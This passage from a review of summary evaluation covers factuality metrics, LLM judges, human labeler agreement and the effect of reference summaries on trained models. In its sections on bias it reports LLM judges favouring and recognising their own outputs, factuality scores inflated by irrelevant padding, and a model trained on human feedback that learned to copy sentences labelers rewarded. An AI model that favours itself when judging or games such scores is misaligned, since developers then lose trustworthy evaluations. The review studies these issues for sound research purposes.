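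Equating a metric with a summariser doesn't make the metric useless either. A perfect metric would imply a perfect summariser, and checking a summary can be easier than writing one. The objection matters most when developers try to maximise the score. Deutsch and colleagues accept that faithfulness doesn't need a reference, and recommend using such metrics to diagnose problems rather than to measure progress. A developer who maximised faithfulness alone could end up with a program that copies unimportant sentences.

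### Newer factuality checkers

Later checkers were trained on broader data. *CHI* (2026) describes two of the best known: AlignScore, trained on 4.7 million examples from 15 datasets, and MiniCheck, a smaller model meant to match GPT-4's fact-checking at lower cost. *CHI* objects that a single score hides the type of error, since three wrong names can lower it as much as three wrong numbers.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested both checkers, along with QuestEval, SummaC and two others, largely on text written by large language models. They first trained a simple classifier to predict human judgements from surface features such as word overlap. All six metrics did best on examples where this classifier was confidently right and did poorly on the hard ones, where it was confidently wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because examples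 that people had mislabelled would also tend to fall in the hard group. But the newer checkers held up better than QuestEval and SummaC on cases of medium difficulty, so they seem to be an improvement.

A second test used unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with small edits. The corrections generally raised AlignScore's and MiniCheck's scores, but adding random sentences from the article to the uncorrected summary often raised them by as much or more. MiniCheck's score also tended to fall when a rewording added "not" without changing the meaning. Adding empty phrases could also inflate scores, often by more than the difference between the scores of a less faithful model and a more faithful one. GPT-4o-mini, a general language model prompted to rate faithfulness, was the hardest of the six metrics to manipulate.

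The summaries in that study all predate 2025, and newer tests don't always use newer summaries. *Thomson* (2026) tests how well a frontier model spots unfaithful summaries, using two collections from 2019 and 2020. In the 2020 collection, which comes from XSum, about 10% of the summaries count as faithful, so a model that called every summary unfaithful would be right about 90% of the time.

Current models present the opposite problem, because most of their summaries of ordinary news are probably faithful. In the 2024 benchmark, 97% of GPT-3's XSum summaries already were. Suppose a checker correctly classifies 80% of faithful summaries and 80% of unfaithful ones, about as well as QAFactEval did on the oldest systems. Given 1,000 summaries, 970 of them faithful, it would catch 24 of the 30 unfaithful ones but wrongly flag 194 faithful ones, so only about one flag in nine would be correct.

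## Can a language model stand in for the human judge?

Factuality checkers measure a single quality, and many need thousands of labelled examples first. An LLM judge needs neither a reference summary nor training on human ratings. The developer describes what makes a summary good, provides the article, and asks a general language model to rate one summary or choose between two. The same model can assess coherence, relevance or faithfulness, though not equally well.

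### From a prompt to a score

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) described a method that later studies still copy. The first prompt defines one quality, such as coherence, and GPT-4 turns the definition into a list of steps: identify the article's key points, check whether the summary presents them in a logical order, then give a score from 1 to 5. A second prompt contains these steps, the article and the summary, with an instruction to return only the score.

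Models nearly always answer with a whole number, and often the same one, so many summaries tie. G-Eval separates them by using the probability $p(s)$ that the model assigns to each possible score $s$:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} p(s)\, s .$$

Suppose the most likely score for each of two summaries is 3, with a probability of 0.6. If the remaining 0.4 is on 4 for the first summary and on 2 for the second, their weighted averages are 3.4 and 2.6. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the team asked for each score 20 times and used the frequencies.

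The table shows how well several metrics ranked SummEval's individual summaries in 2023. The figures are Spearman correlations with the experts' ratings. Like Kendall's tau, Spearman correlation runs from −1 to 1. UniEval is a smaller model that scores a text by answering questions about its quality.

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
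| BERTScore | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| UniEval | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

GPT-4 did far better than ROUGE but only slightly better than UniEval, and GPT-3.5 did worse than UniEval. The choice of model mattered much more than the list of steps. Without the steps, GPT-4's average fell only from 0.51 to 0.50. On a separate set of XSum summaries, G-Eval with GPT-4 correlated at 0.54 with human judgements of faithfulness, while ROUGE-L correlated at −0.01, in line with its later result on XSum in *LLM-ReSum*.

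A judge can also choose between two summaries. In *Large Language Models are Diverse Role-Players for Summarization Evaluation*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-3 on the 2022 CNN and BBC articles that Goyal, Li and Durrett had used. GPT-3's choices correlated with the readers' preferences at 0.71 and 0.69, compared with 0.47 for ROUGE-1 on both sets. Pooling GPT-3's votes across several roles, such as a critic, a news author and likely readers of the article, raised the correlations to 0.82 and 0.78.

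This was an easy test because Wu and colleagues kept only summaries that at least two annotators had called the best or the worst of three, which removed the close cases. Every method also compared the candidates with a summary written by GPT-3, which had written most of the annotators' favourites. This probably helped both ROUGE and the judge.

### Newer judges on SummEval

Several 2026 studies tested newer judges on the older systems' summaries in SummEval. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model as judges. Their correlation with the experts, averaged over the four qualities, rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. One expert's ratings correlated at 0.76 with those of the other two, but the experts had seen one another's first-round scores before giving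 their final ones, which would raise that figure.

The same 32-billion-parameter judge had a correlation of only 0.04 with SummEval's crowd workers. The crowd workers disagreed with the experts just as much, so the low correlation isn't a fault in the judge. A claim that a judge "agrees with people" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people.

The wording of the prompt can also matter a lot. Haldar, Cho and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 and the newer Qwen 3.5 as judges in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026). On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, both models' agreement with the experts was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance. For fluency, it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. One possible reason is that the prompt told the judges to look for formatting problems, and SummEval's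 summaries are all in lower case.

Haldar and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' ratings from a few dozen features of each judge's internal activity. For fluency, it reached 0.56 with Gemma and 0.60 with Qwen. The models' internal activity evidently contained useful information about fluency that was missing from their reported scores. The comparison favours the classifier, though, because its training data included the experts' ratings and other summaries by the same systems. Gemma's reported score still predicted consistency better than the classifier did.

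*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that model judges are also most erratic on consistency. The team collected ratings from 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The larger models ranked the summaries' overall quality much as the experts did, with a correlation of 0.69. The team then predicted every rating from the summary's overall quality, the rater's strictness and the criterion being rated, and called a case hard if the ratings strayed far from the prediction. By this measure, 75% of the consistency cases were hard for the models and 51% for people, compared with 35% and 57% of the coherence cases.

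### Order, length and other influences

A model judge's choice can depend on which summary comes first. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave three models pairs of news summaries in both orders. Swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and either average the model's confidence or treat a reversal as a tie.

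Later models are still swayed by the order of the summaries. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles from 2025 and four judges compare the results. Even among summaries of nearly equal length, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of choices, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Choosing at random would produce reversals in 50% of pairs. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge tended to pick whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt.

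Zarei and colleagues let the judges answer "equal" and asked them to assess each criterion before deciding, which reduced these inconsistencies by 44% to 65%. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, since a judge that always answered "equal" would never contradict itself. The study did not compare the judges' choices with those of readers.

Length had a larger effect. Before the team controlled for it, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, although the average gap between winner and loser was only 13 or 14 words. Once each summary had to be about a tenth as long as its article, the longer one won 57%. Part of the original advantage may have been justified, since OpenAI's labelers had also given longer summaries higher ratings.

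Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz (2025), in *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT*, looked for other features that correlate with ratings on SummEval. For both people and GPT models, the strongest correlation was with how well a small language model could predict the summary's words from the article. Word count and the number of difficult words also correlated with the ratings. People's relevance ratings correlated with word-level features like these, while their coherence ratings correlated with sentence-level features such as readability scores. The GPT models' ratings correlated with the word-level features about equally for both qualities, which suggests that the models distinguished coherence from relevance less clearly than people did.

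These are correlations, so they don't show that either group used the features to decide. For example, copied sentences are easy to predict from the article, so the main result may partly reflect copying. The team also prompted the judges with a list of the features that track human ratings, but this raised their correlation with people by at most 0.06. The original GPT-4 agreed with people more than the newer GPT-4o-mini and the two small versions of GPT-4.1 did.

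### Do judges undervalue human writing?

*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this question. It collected more than 94,000 judgements comparing a human summary with a machine-written one. The articles came from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum, a dataset of how-to articles. To limit the effect of length, the team kept only the 562 articles whose human summary had 95 to 105 words, and asked the models for summaries of about 100 words.

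Nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters acted as judges, including versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Each compared every pair of summaries in both orders. If it picked the same summary twice, that summary won; otherwise, the pair counted as a tie. The team measured each machine summary's overlap with the human one by averaging two ROUGE and two BLEU scores. Ordinary machine summaries all scored below 0.55, so the team created closer matches by having models rephrase the human summary while keeping its long phrases.

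The judges rarely chose the human summary, however much it overlapped with the machine one. All but the smallest judge, a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, chose the machine summary more often as overlap fell. This pattern held whether a judge tended to favour the first or last summary, and even when the same small Gemma model wrote the machine summary. As overlap rose, ties became the most common result. With Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model as the judge, machine summaries won less than a quarter of comparisons once overlap passed 0.5.

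Fang and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards machine writing, perhaps because language models share some feature of style. But some of the trend would appear with any judge. Ties should become more common as overlap rises, because the two summaries are more alike. The closest matches were also rewrites of the human summary with the same facts, so they were unlikely to be much better or worse than it.

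The judges may also have been right, since many of CNN/DailyMail's references are poor. Low overlap with a poor reference could mean the model chose better facts. But the references in this study were about twice as long as is typical for CNN/DailyMail, so they may have omitted less. The study collected no human judgements and had only one human summary per article, so it can't show whether the judges were biased or the summaries they preferred were better.

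Human readers could settle whether the model judges' preference reflects quality or bias by comparing the same pairs without knowing who wrote each summary. Suppose the judges chose the machine summary in 80% of low-overlap pairs. If readers chose it in 78%, the preference would mostly reflect quality, but if readers split evenly, the judges would be biased. Using good human summaries would make the test more informative, because a preference for the machine text would then be harder to attribute to quality.

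Liu and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with G-Eval in 2023. They used the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, in which annotators had liked the freelancers' summaries about as much as GPT-3's. G-Eval gave the GPT-3 summaries higher average scores, even for the pairs where annotators had preferred the freelancer's. That points to a bias, although the annotators agreed so little on these pairs that many of those preferences may have been noise. The overall result is more convincing, because G-Eval favored GPT-3's summaries when people had rated the two sources about equally.

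Frontier models of early 2026, by contrast, did not appear to have a strong bias towards machine writing. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues also used their five summarisers as judges, excluding each model's verdicts on its own summaries. The judges preferred the human references to each model's summaries in 70% to 95% of comparisons, slightly more often than the crowd workers did. With a strong bias towards machine writing, they should have preferred the references less often than the crowd workers.

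Judges therefore don't always reject human summaries. These judges were far larger than Fang and colleagues' and were given better references, so it isn't clear which difference mattered more. Matching win rates also don't show that the judges and the crowd agreed on each item.

### Favouring their own summaries

A model may favour its own output in particular. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise articles from XSum and CNN/DailyMail, then judge the summaries without being told who wrote them. All three favoured their own summaries most strongly when comparing them with human ones. The human summaries were the datasets' references, so some of that preference was probably justified.

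Human annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's in 57% of pairs and to Llama 2's in 63%. As a judge, GPT-4 chose its own summaries clearly more often than the annotators did.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models recognised their own writing. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. When the team trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries grew as their recognition improved. Training on unrelated tasks, such as judging length, had no separate effect. Swapping the labels showing who wrote each summary reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on XSum, but made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail.

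*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation. A model that writes a poor answer may also be bad at judging answers to that question, and an unsure judge will sometimes pick its own by chance. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and checked whether the judge still chose the inferior answer. Across repeats of four earlier studies, including the one on summaries, about half of the results lost statistical significance. On general questions, one version of Qwen2.5 chose its own worse answers 38% of the time, 5 points more often than it chose another model's. A Gemma model chose its own 44% of the time, 23 points more often than another model's. For summaries, GPT-5 decided which text was worse, so that part of the correction depends on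 another LLM judge.

Other recent results on self-preference also vary. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120b both wrote and judged summaries, and overall it didn't favour its own more than the other judges did. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference in blind tests on a task that avoids generated text, but telling a judge that a selection was its own raised the score. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found some self-preference in every judge it tested on medical answers. The size of the effect is hard to predict, so it is safer to hide authorship and use a judge that isn't among the models being compared.

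### Checking summaries against the article

Language-model judges have done less well against metrics built for one task. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, used SEAHORSE, a 2023 collection of more than 100,000 human judgements of summaries in several languages. He gave language models the human raters' instructions and asked whether each of 7,793 summaries was supported by its article. The models' answers correlated with the raters' at 0.42 to 0.50. An older metric that SEAHORSE's creators had trained for this question reached 0.59. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason at length before answering, did not match it.

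The older metric had learned from SEAHORSE's own ratings, including any habits peculiar to its raters. The language models' answers matched the raters' between 70% and 74% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. On these figures, a prompted model agrees with a rater about as often as another rater would. Gehrmann acknowledges that flaws in the annotations could have lowered the models' scores, and that another study found that LLM judges outperformed dedicated metrics in similar tests.

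This is consistent with G-Eval's large lead over ROUGE, because a judge that reads the article has an obvious advantage over ROUGE but not over a metric trained on thousands of similar judgements.

GPT-5 and Gemini gave the same answer 89% of the time, far more often than either matched the raters. They must therefore give the same answer in many of the cases where they differ from people. Taking a majority vote or averaging their scores would not remove those shared disagreements.

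### Which decisions can a judge make?

A judge that makes random errors needs many articles to rank two systems correctly. Suppose readers prefer system A's summary for 60% of articles, and the judge picks the readers' choice 70% of the time, whichever system wrote it. The judge will choose A for

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54$$

of the articles. With 1,000 articles, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so A's lead is unlikely to be chance. With 100, it is about 5 points, and the lead could easily be noise.

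The calculation assumes that the judge's errors favour neither system. If A writes shorter summaries and the judge chooses it 5 points less often as a result, the judge will choose B for 51% of articles, and adding more articles will only make the wrong answer look more certain. A judge is therefore accurate enough to compare versions of one summariser that write at similar lengths, or to screen out clearly worse ones, if the developer runs each comparison in both orders and checks a sample of the judge's choices against those of readers. It is better than ROUGE for these uses, especially when one system has learned to imitate the references.

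Judging a single summary is harder. If a news site used a judge like those in Gehrmann's test to block unsupported summaries, more than a quarter of the judge's verdicts would differ from a human rater's. The judge could still choose which summaries an editor should read first. Human readers should decide whether a model now writes better summaries than people do, because any bias the judge had towards machine writing would directly affect the answer.

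## How reliable is human preference as the standard?

Researchers test a metric or an LLM judge by how often it matches people's preferences. But two people who read the same pair of summaries often choose differently, and when they do agree, the reason may be length or a confident tone rather than quality. A metric's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often people disagree with each other and how much length and tone influence their choices.

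### How often do two people agree?

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people agreed on which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. When both summaries came from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The standard errors were 2 and 4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least skilled labelers and the closest pairs to about 85% for the most skilled labelers and the easiest pairs.

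The 77% shows that people can learn to apply the researchers' idea of a good summary. It doesn't show that ordinary readers would agree with the researchers that often, because the team trained its labelers on shared examples, explained its own choices to them, kept those who agreed with it often enough and dismissed the weakest.

Goyal and colleagues, by contrast, gave annotators no definition of quality and asked which summaries they would like to see while browsing the web. GPT-3 clearly won by majority vote, but the three annotators unanimously chose it for fewer than 30% of the articles. For more than 60%, at least one annotator voted for the runner-up, which was BRIO for CNN and T0 for the BBC.

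Zhang and colleagues reported agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is how much the annotators disagree, and $D_e$ is how much they would disagree if they gave the same mix of answers at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Their six annotators each compared the same 100 pairs of summaries, one by a freelance writer and one by instruction-tuned GPT-3, without knowing which was which. The team matched the summaries' lengths, which averaged 53 words for the freelancers and 52 for GPT-3. Annotators said which summary they preferred overall and which contained more facts, or called the pair equal. Alpha was 0.32 for the question about facts and only 0.07 for overall preference. If annotators had preferred the freelancers and GPT-3 equally often and never called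 a pair equal, an alpha of 0.07 would mean that two annotators disagreed on about 47% of pairs, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random.

The annotators may have disagreed for reasons other than carelessness. Overall, they liked the two sources equally, and people agree less when two summaries are equally good. The team had also rejected applicants whose answers about facts differed from its own, which probably raised agreement on the factual question.

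Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had more trouble with their labelers in an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They asked people to pick the best of four outputs, so random choice would match 25% of the time. To put the studies on a similar scale, the last column of the table divides agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. For Zhang and colleagues, the column gives alpha instead.

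| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: researchers with one another | 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Ziegler and colleagues: researchers with labelers, Reddit posts | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researchers with one another, Reddit posts | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researchers with labelers, Reddit posts | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
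| Stiennon and colleagues: labelers with one another, CNN/DailyMail | 67% | 50% | 0.34 |
| Zhang and colleagues: annotators on number of facts | – | – | 0.32 |
| Zhang and colleagues: annotators on overall preference | – | – | 0.07 |

The researchers agreed with each other about as often in both OpenAI projects, so the second set of comparisons was probably no easier. But the labelers' agreement with the researchers nearly doubled from the first project to the second. The most likely reason is closer training and supervision, although the projects also used different models and numbers of options.

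Labeler disagreement limits how closely any metric can match human preferences. Suppose a metric always picks the summary that most labelers prefer, and that this majority is the same share $p$ of labelers in every pair. Two labelers then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Setting this to the 67% observed on CNN/DailyMail gives $p = 0.79$, so this ideal metric would match a single labeler on 79% of pairs. If labelers are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would match only 67%. The ceiling for a metric's pairwise agreement on such data is therefore somewhere between 67% and 79%, not 100%.

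### Noise, bias and taste

Some disagreement is noise, as when a tired labeler overlooks a detail and would choose differently the next day. Such slips are independent across labelers, so a majority vote removes many of them. Stiennon and colleagues found that using the majority choice of three labelers instead of one labeler's choice raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

A rough calculation suggests that this is most of the gain we would expect if people disagreed only because of independent mistakes. Labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time, which by the formula above means each picks the better summary about 83% of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher on about 79% of pairs. If all the disagreement had come from pairs on which opinion was evenly split, voting would not have increased agreement.

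Bias is a pull that people share, such as a fondness for long summaries. As with a metric's systematic errors, averaging doesn't remove it.

Real differences of taste are harder to recognise, because a vote hides them. In the Mill Bridge example, a person who walks to work would want the summary that mentions the footbridge, while a driver might prefer the shorter one, and neither would be mistaken. A majority vote would give the preference of whichever group was larger in the sample, and a larger sample wouldn't make that the right answer for the others.

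Zhang and colleagues found signs of such differences. The overall result was even, but some annotators leaned towards GPT-3 and others towards the freelancers, and the team describes these preferences as stable. The overall result therefore describes some individual readers poorly.

Discussion can also reduce disagreement. Stiennon and colleagues agreed on about 95% of a set of comparisons after discussing them. Some researchers had presumably missed something that a colleague pointed out, but others may just have accepted a colleague's priorities.

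### Longer summaries

On CNN/DailyMail, always picking the longer summary, regardless of content, matched an individual labeler's preference on 62.4% of pairs, while ROUGE, the field's standard metric, matched it on 55.2%. Both summaries in each pair came from one 6.7-billion-parameter model that Stiennon and colleagues had trained on the dataset's reference summaries.

The order reversed when the team compared the same rules with the majority choice of three or more labelers. ROUGE matched 75.0% of those choices and length 57.5%. But the standard errors are about 7 and 8 points, and in a similar test on Reddit summaries from a model trained on human feedback, length matched the majority choice 80% of the time and ROUGE 35%. The group results are too noisy to show whether groups are less swayed by length than individuals are.

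A regression can estimate how much of one system's lead comes from length. For each comparison of a summary by system A with one by system B, Stiennon and colleagues modelled the probability $P$ that a labeler prefers A's summary from the two systems' identities and the ratio of the lengths. In its simplest form, such a model is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = q_A - q_B + b\,\log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B},$$

where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths, $q_A$ and $q_B$ measure how much labelers like each system apart from length, and $b$ measures the effect of length. The computer finds the values that best fit all the comparisons. Because the two lengths vary from post to post, it can separate $b$ from the $q$ terms. Setting the lengths equal makes the last term zero and leaves a preference adjusted for length.

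Labelers preferred the summaries of the team's largest human-feedback model to Reddit users' own summaries about 70% of the time. Adjusting for length lowered this to about 65%. In log-odds, that is a fall from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounted for roughly a quarter of the preference. Length also accounted for about a third of that model's lead over a same-sized model trained only to imitate the users' summaries.

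The regression can't show whether the preference for length is a bias, because longer summaries can also cover more, and labelers' coverage scores correlated closely with their overall scores. On CNN/DailyMail, 100 extra characters were associated with a gain of 0.14 points on the seven-point scale for the reference summaries, but 0.87 points for those of the human-feedback model, which were about half as long. If people simply liked long texts, the two gains should be about the same, so what the extra words contain, or how short the summary was to begin with, evidently matters too.

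Goyal and colleagues found much weaker effects of length. GPT-3's summaries averaged nine words more than its rivals', but the correlation between its extra length and its extra votes was only 0.17 on CNN and 0.02 on the BBC. This test could miss a general advantage from length, because it measures whether GPT-3 did better on the articles where its summaries had the most extra words. If nine extra words helped it about equally on every article, the correlation would still be near zero.

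### Copied sentences

Ziegler and colleagues found that their labelers were rewarding copying, which the team had not intended. Labelers preferred lead-3, which is just the first three sentences of the text, to the reference summaries on 89% of CNN/DailyMail articles and 97% of Reddit posts. A model trained on the labelers' choices learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 98% of the time on CNN/DailyMail and 71% on Reddit.

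The team offered two explanations. Copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model made only supported statements in 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit ones, compared with 19 and 8 for a model trained on the references. On this account, the labelers were right to prefer copied text to rephrased text that was often false.

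But accuracy alone didn't seem enough to explain why labelers so strongly preferred lead-3 to summaries written by people. The team suspected that some labelers were saving time by looking mainly for copied sentences, which are much quicker to check against the article than paraphrases. CNN/DailyMail's references are poor enough to deserve some of those losses, though, and the study can't show how many.

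Human judges don't always seem to take the shortcut. Stiennon and colleagues' better-trained labelers chose the CNN/DailyMail summary that copied more only 49.6% of the time, no more often than chance. On Reddit summaries, they chose it between 53% and 58% of the time, depending on the model.

One of the six annotators in the freelancer comparison had also written summaries for Zhang and colleagues. This annotator rephrased heavily when writing, copying passages of only 2.5 words on average, but preferred GPT-3's summaries, which had much longer copied passages, in 57% of 100 pairs. That is not clearly different from an even split, but the annotator did not favour their own style, which a good writer might be expected to prefer. A dataset of summaries people write could therefore teach a model a different style from a dataset of summaries people choose.

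### What readers fail to notice

The most important shared weakness is poor attention to facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested for it in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers gave 900 texts an overall score from 1 to 5. A separate group checked each text for ten kinds of error, including false statements and statements that misrepresent the request, which for a summary means misrepresenting the source.

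The team then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, much more than false and unfaithful statements did.

Measurement error may explain part of that difference. Crowd workers agreed well on whether a text was a refusal (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but less well on whether it was false (0.64). When many of the labels for a type of error are wrong, a regression underestimates the effect of that error, so the low weight may understate how much raters minded the false statements they noticed.

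A second experiment tested which errors crowd workers noticed. Hidden instructions made the models write more or less assertively, and the researchers checked 300 texts for each kind of error themselves. Crowd workers found fewer false and unfaithful statements than the researchers did, and they missed more of them when the tone was assertive. They also thought cautious texts contained more false statements than texts written without instructions about tone. The researchers found fewer in the cautious texts, apparently because those texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

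This is the most direct evidence that raters overlook unfaithful statements, but the researchers used their own marks as the correct answers, news summaries were only one of the three tasks, and the models date from 2023 or earlier. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, which could make the remaining ones harder to spot.

More recent studies address the question only indirectly. *LLM or Human?* (2026) asked readers whether research abstracts were written by a person, written by a language model, or written by a person and edited by a model. They were right in 35 of 98 judgements, about as often as if they had guessed, and recognised a fully machine-written abstract 3 times out of 33. One reader praised such an abstract as the work of a "well educated researcher". Readers evidently can't rely on recognising machine-written text to know when to check the facts, but the study didn't test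 whether they would have found errors.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people about hallucinations, statements that a model makes up. Of those surveyed, 68% said they had encountered one, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. Among those who had, 58% said poor content was the main sign. A false statement in a well-written summary gives no such sign, and the survey couldn't count errors its respondents never noticed.

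### One verdict, several ratings or a task

Asking readers for one overall preference lets them make their own trade-offs, so researchers don't have to decide in advance how many points to deduct for a missing fact. Goyal and colleagues left quality undefined for this reason. Readers' preferences also predict fairly directly which summary similar readers would choose.

But a single preference vote doesn't show why a labeler chose one summary over another. Stiennon and colleagues give an example in which a woman writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covers most of her worries but wrongly says that she doubts whether to try on dresses. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. The team picked this example because it was hard,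 but it shows how a vote can combine judgements about accuracy and coverage without recording either separately.

Rating each aspect separately keeps such judgements apart, and raters usually agree more when the question is narrow. Agreement was higher on the number of facts than on overall preference, and higher still when crowd workers checked one atomic content unit at a time. However, Zhang and colleagues found in a pilot that annotators couldn't distinguish coherence or relevance from their overall preference.

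Hosking and colleagues saw a similar problem when they showed raters texts that answered a different request. Raters correctly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also marked them as false more often, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make a statement false. A bad first impression seems to have affected every rating. Precise instructions and trained raters would help, but someone must still decide how to weigh accuracy against coverage.

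Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking people to describe a problem with the summary or to correct it. Two readers may disagree about which of two problems is worse and still accept that both are real.

The third option is to test whether people can use the summary. An evaluator could ask readers of the Mill Bridge summaries, who haven't seen the article, when the closure starts and whether people can still cross on foot. A wrong date in the summary would lead to a wrong answer even from a reader who thought the summary excellent, and extra length would help only if it contained something useful. Zhang and colleagues favour tying evaluation to real applications because users' needs are clearer there, and Goyal and colleagues call use in practice the ultimate test, but neither team ran such a test.

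Testing summaries with a task takes longer than asking for ratings, readers may already know some of the answers, and whoever writes the questions decides which facts matter. A summary that helps commuters plan a journey may be useless to a shopkeeper who wants to know about lost trade. The method works best when the developer knows what the summaries are for. For general news, where readers want different things, overall preference is a reasonable measure of appeal if the study compares summaries of similar length and reports how often raters agreed. It is a poor measure of faithfulness, which trained people should assess by checking each statement against the article.

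## What happens to models trained on these references or selected by them?

To fine-tune a summariser, developers adjust it until the reference for each training article is as probable as possible. If $a$ is the article and $x_t$ is word number $t$ of its reference, training lowers the log loss

$$-\sum_{t}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a),$$

which grows whenever the model gives a low probability to the next word of the reference. The formula treats every word alike, whether or not the article supports it.

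### Why the errors come with the content

Suppose 30% of the references in a training set name a day of the week, and nothing in the articles indicates which references do so or which day they name. If the model names a day with probability $q$, the choice of whether to name one adds an average of $-0.3\log q - 0.7\log(1-q)$ to the loss, which is lowest at $q = 0.3$. A model that never named a day would have an infinite loss. The model with the lowest loss names a day in 30% of its summaries, and most of those days are wrong.

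Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, found that some reference summaries of medical research contain the phrase "The evidence is current to" with a date that the source doesn't mention. Models trained on these references learned to write the phrase with incorrect dates.

In the 2024 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, annotators rated 57% of Pegasus's XSum summaries and 58% of BRIO's as faithful. Both rates are low, but higher than the 37% for the reference summaries.

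Beam search may explain how the two fine-tuned models did better than the references they had learned from. It looks for the most probable summary as a whole. In the weekday example, it would leave the day out, because each particular day is less probable than no day at all. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, had people rate the factual accuracy of one model's headlines, which averaged 3.51 with beam search and 2.96 when words were sampled from the model's probabilities. But beam search can't remove an unsupported detail to which the model gives a very high probability, such as a politician's first name or party.

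Instruction-tuned GPT-3 was much more faithful than either model, but that doesn't show how much harm the references did, because GPT-3 is also far larger and was trained differently.

### Five references in a prompt

Zhang and colleagues ran a better test, which changed only the prompt and kept the model the same. They ran several models with no examples, then again with five articles and their reference summaries. Each cell in the table gives the rating without examples, then with them.

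| Model | Dataset | Faithfulness (0–1) | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, largest | XSum | 0.97 → 0.77 | 4.41 → 4.83 | 4.28 → 4.33 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, middle | XSum | 0.96 → 0.85 | 4.27 → 4.28 | 4.34 → 3.80 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, smallest | XSum | 0.81 → 0.63 | 3.90 → 3.54 | 3.87 → 3.07 |
| GPT-3 without instruction tuning, largest | XSum | 0.80 → 0.69 | 2.78 → 4.69 | 3.52 → 4.03 |
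| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, largest | CNN/DailyMail | 0.99 → 0.98 | 4.15 → 4.13 | 4.60 → 4.49 |
| GPT-3 without instruction tuning, largest | CNN/DailyMail | 0.76 → 0.99 | 2.65 → 3.95 | 3.50 → 4.34 |

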